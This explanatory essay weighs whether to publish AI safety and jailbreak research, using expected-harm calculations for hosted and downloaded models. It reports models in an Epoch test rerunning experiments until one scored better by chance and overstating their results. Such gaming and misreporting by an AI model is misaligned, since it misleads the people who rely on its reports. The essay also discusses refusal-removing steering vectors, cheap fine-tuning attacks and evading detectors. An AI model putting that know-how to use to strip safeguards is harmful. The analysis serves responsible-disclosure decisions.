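A paper does little extra harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not discount a paper's harm on the grounds that another group may soon publish the same thing. If ten groups each used that excuse, all ten would publish. They say a researcher should instead ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. They apply the same reasoning to the claim that a paper adds little to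 the existing literature. That seems too strict, because the field cannot withdraw papers that are already public.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment and considerable further knowledge. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, who may learn how to avoid a detector by reading a description of it.

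The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply its findings but not to discover them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". It includes most experts if only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery. If the publication is a finished tool, the zone also includes people who can do little more than run it.

How much publication helps defenders likewise depends on whether they would have known anyway and whether they can use the knowledge. They also need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Blaze knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and each building's owner would have had to replace the locks. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.

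Software flaws are much easier to deal with. A maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and there are so many flaws that attackers would probably have found some of them without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI research is less favourable to defenders than research on software flaws, and that publishing it will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and a software update can't change people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

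That reason is weaker for findings about a model's safeguards, because safeguards are software that a developer can change. In this respect, a paper on how refusals fail is closer to a report of a software flaw than to a program that writes fake news.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates these considerations. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a model in a particular way, and each would do 1 unit of harm if nothing stopped it. Twenty will work out the necessary technique themselves. If a researcher publishes it, a quarter of the other 80 will also be able to use it, bringing the total to 40 groups.

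Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the defenders would notice the weakness without the paper, and that they will certainly notice it if she publishes. Once they know, there is an 80 percent chance that they find a fix that works. The model is a hosted one, which runs on its developer's servers, so a fix protects every copy at once. Then:

Expected harm = groups with the technique × (1 − chance that a fix stops them)

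- Not published: 20 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 16
- Published: 40 × (1 − 0.8) = 8

Publishing doubles the number of capable attackers and still halves the harm.

Now suppose the model is one that people download, and a fix reaches only a quarter of the copies that matter.

- Not published: 20 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.25) = 19
- Published: 40 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 32

Changing only the share of copies that the fix reaches can reverse the answer. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing reduces harm only if that share is more than about 71 percent. Even a quarter may be too optimistic, because an attacker who runs the model at home will not install an update that makes it refuse. If every attacker ran the model at home and skipped the update, the fix would not stop any of them.

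For the downloaded model, publishing would instead reduce harm if more than about 57 of the 100 groups would have found the technique anyway, or if fewer than about 5 percent of the rest could use it.

Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to compare every way of disclosing a result, not just publishing it or keeping quiet. In the hosted case, telling only the developer would reduce the harm to 4, because the developer could fix the model without adding any attackers. This assumes the developer is as likely to find a fix alone as with outside help. If the developer's chance of finding one alone fell below 60 percent, publishing would be better.

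### Theory, methods, code and parameters

The four kinds of research output differ most in how many people could use them. The example in the table varies only that number.

| Output | Share of the other 80 groups able to use it | Harm if published, hosted model (16 if not) | Harm if published, downloaded model (19 if not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | 2% | 4.3 | 17.3 |
| Method | 10% | 5.6 | 22.4 |
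| Code | 25% | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| Ready-made parameters | 80% | 16.8 | 67.2 |

On these numbers, publishing theory helps whether or not the model is hosted, publishing methods and code helps only if it is hosted, and publishing parameters hurts either way.

The pattern is more believable than the figures. Defenders would probably learn less from a finished file than from the method used to make it, which further weakens the case for publishing the file. A general theory might not give defenders enough detail to build a fix, and an important new theory would also be the hardest thing for attackers to discover on their own.

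Outsiders can't load a steering vector into a model that runs on a company's servers, so the ready-made item in the hosted column would have to be something like a working jailbreak that anyone could paste into a chat window. Someone who had stolen the weights could load a vector, and a fix on the company's servers wouldn't reach the stolen copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect a trained model's parameters to matter most to people who can't afford to train the model themselves. A steering vector costs little to make, so publishing one mainly helps people who don't know how to make it.

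The comparison between attackers and defenders fits research on persistent agents less well, because the danger often comes from the agent rather than from someone who wants to do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can treat careless users much like attackers. A careless company gains almost nothing from learning that agents break more rules when the official route is blocked, while a careful company can respond by giving its agents an approved way to report that they are stuck. A training method that makes agents more persistent would have nearly the opposite effect, because the careless company would readily use it.

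### Would attackers find it anyway?

In the example, 20 of the 100 groups could discover the technique without help. AI might raise that number by doing the research for some of the others. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that, in a test by the research group Epoch AI, recent models could not reinvent a result they had never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. Developers training a model on programming or mathematics usually give each attempt a single score, which contains very little information about what went wrong. According to the paper, SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a crashed program, without needing a separate model as a teacher.

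Epoch gave the models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each, without internet access, and asked them to beat a strong existing method. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

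Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. An attacker relying on the models would have needed to know enough to notice this.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 did not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

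A published finding can now end up in the next generation of models and reach people who never read the paper. But in these further tests, knowing about SDPO was not enough to make it work. An attacker might need the code as well as the paper to use a difficult method, which is a reason to consider the release of code separately.

The test is a limited guide to safety findings because its only target was SDPO, which is much harder to invent than a steering vector. The basic recipe for steering is also public, so an attacker doesn't need to rediscover it. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a second test, in which agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions without human help, but the original researchers rejected their answers. Making a refusal vector from a known recipe is mostly engineering, so together the two tests support withholding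 a deep new idea more than withholding a file such as a refusal vector.

Attackers would also work alongside the models, whereas Epoch's agents worked alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours of active work as those using the older Opus 4.6 made in eight. A group that can run its experiments almost twice as fast will probably rediscover some things sooner, although speeding up a script is not the same as having a new idea.

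Epoch's result may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A researcher who withholds a finding in December 2026 because AI can't rediscover it should check within months whether that is still true.

### How soon attackers get a comparable model

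Someone who wants to steer a model as good as the best closed models can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that wait by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding the date a publicly available closed model first reached it.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4.

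Other estimates of open models' lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for hacking in October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag on long agent tasks at about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily prepare their models for a test they haven't seen, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

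An attacker with one home computer has to wait longer for a model that matches the leading ones than someone who can rent a rack of processors does. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year.

A head start of a few months can help defenders if they use it. Anthropic at first gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within about five months of Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai had released the weights of a model with similar abilities.

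This is fairly good evidence that a head start can help defenders, although it comes from the company that chose the policy. Anthropic was withholding a model, not a paper, and finding a flaw does not fix it. Delaying a safety paper would give defenders a similar head start only if someone showed it to them before publication.

The lag gives no protection against weaknesses that already exist in downloadable models. Goyal and Daumé studied models that anyone could already steer, so nobody had to wait for a better model.

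### Fixes that reach everyone and fixes that don't

In the worked example, the fix arrives at the same moment as the attack. In practice, attackers race to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, and publishing the fix can start that race. Mozilla publishes changes to its Firefox browser before it sends them to users, so an attacker can study a fix that most people don't yet have.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave Firefox's public security fixes to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3. They asked it to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who visited. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole experiment on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including the work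 of building a realistic test environment, so a first-time attacker might pay more than $1,000.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release. They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and release them sooner. They don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

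A developer that hosts its model can avoid much of this problem. It can change the model on its servers without showing anyone the change, and attackers lose access to the old version when the developer switches it off. Anthropic's classifier for the Amazon bypass reached every user this way, but it did not remove the general weakness that makes new jailbreaks possible, so a developer can be likely to fix one jailbreak and still be unlikely to stop the next.

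Some fixes are detectors, and publishing a detector can help people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. After the team's detector had filtered Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to spot, unless the detector could train on many new examples. A company that monitors its models' activations might reasonably publish how its monitor works but keep the parameters of the deployed version private.

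A developer has much less control over downloaded weights. Gomes points out that free tools let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no provider sees what they do. By 2025, the Hugging Face site held more than two million public models. Many people share their own altered versions there, so a weakness could survive in copies the original developer doesn't know about.

But attackers have other ways to remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, who undermined a model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten carefully chosen examples, for less than 20 cents. If attackers can do that, a new steering vector for switching off refusals helps them very little. In the example, many more than 20 of the 100 groups would already have something just as good, so publication could again reduce harm. The benefit would come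 mostly from warning people who build products on such models and from improving later releases.

Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on a hosted model, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. A hosted model is therefore safer mainly when its developer limits or checks what customers can change.

### Who takes up what researchers publish

A published attack or defence has no direct effect unless someone uses it. There are some documented cases of people using AI research. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and released it, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. On the defenders' side, Anthropic drew on its own team's research for its production monitors, but it didn't need that research to be published.

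Researchers are also making published work easier to use. Barez and colleagues released notebooks of worked examples that reproduce key findings in interpretability. These should help students and smaller companies most, since those groups have the least experience, but the notebooks also lower the skill an attacker needs. Download counts would not show how many readers were defenders.

In recent experiments, Ament and colleagues measured what a model could do with published fixes in a test environment, not how often criminals do this. Owen and Bye measured what AI could discover alone. Shevlane and Dafoe explain which quantities matter but don't estimate them. None of them estimated what share of would-be attackers could use a steering paper, or how many developers would change a model after reading one, so those figures in the worked example remain guesses.

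Companies that host models are in the best position to measure some of the effects of publishing a jailbreak. They could use their logs to check how often people tried it before and after publication, how many attempts worked, and when a fix took effect. Nobody could collect equivalent records for models that people run on their own machines, and the example suggests that publication is most likely to do harm there.
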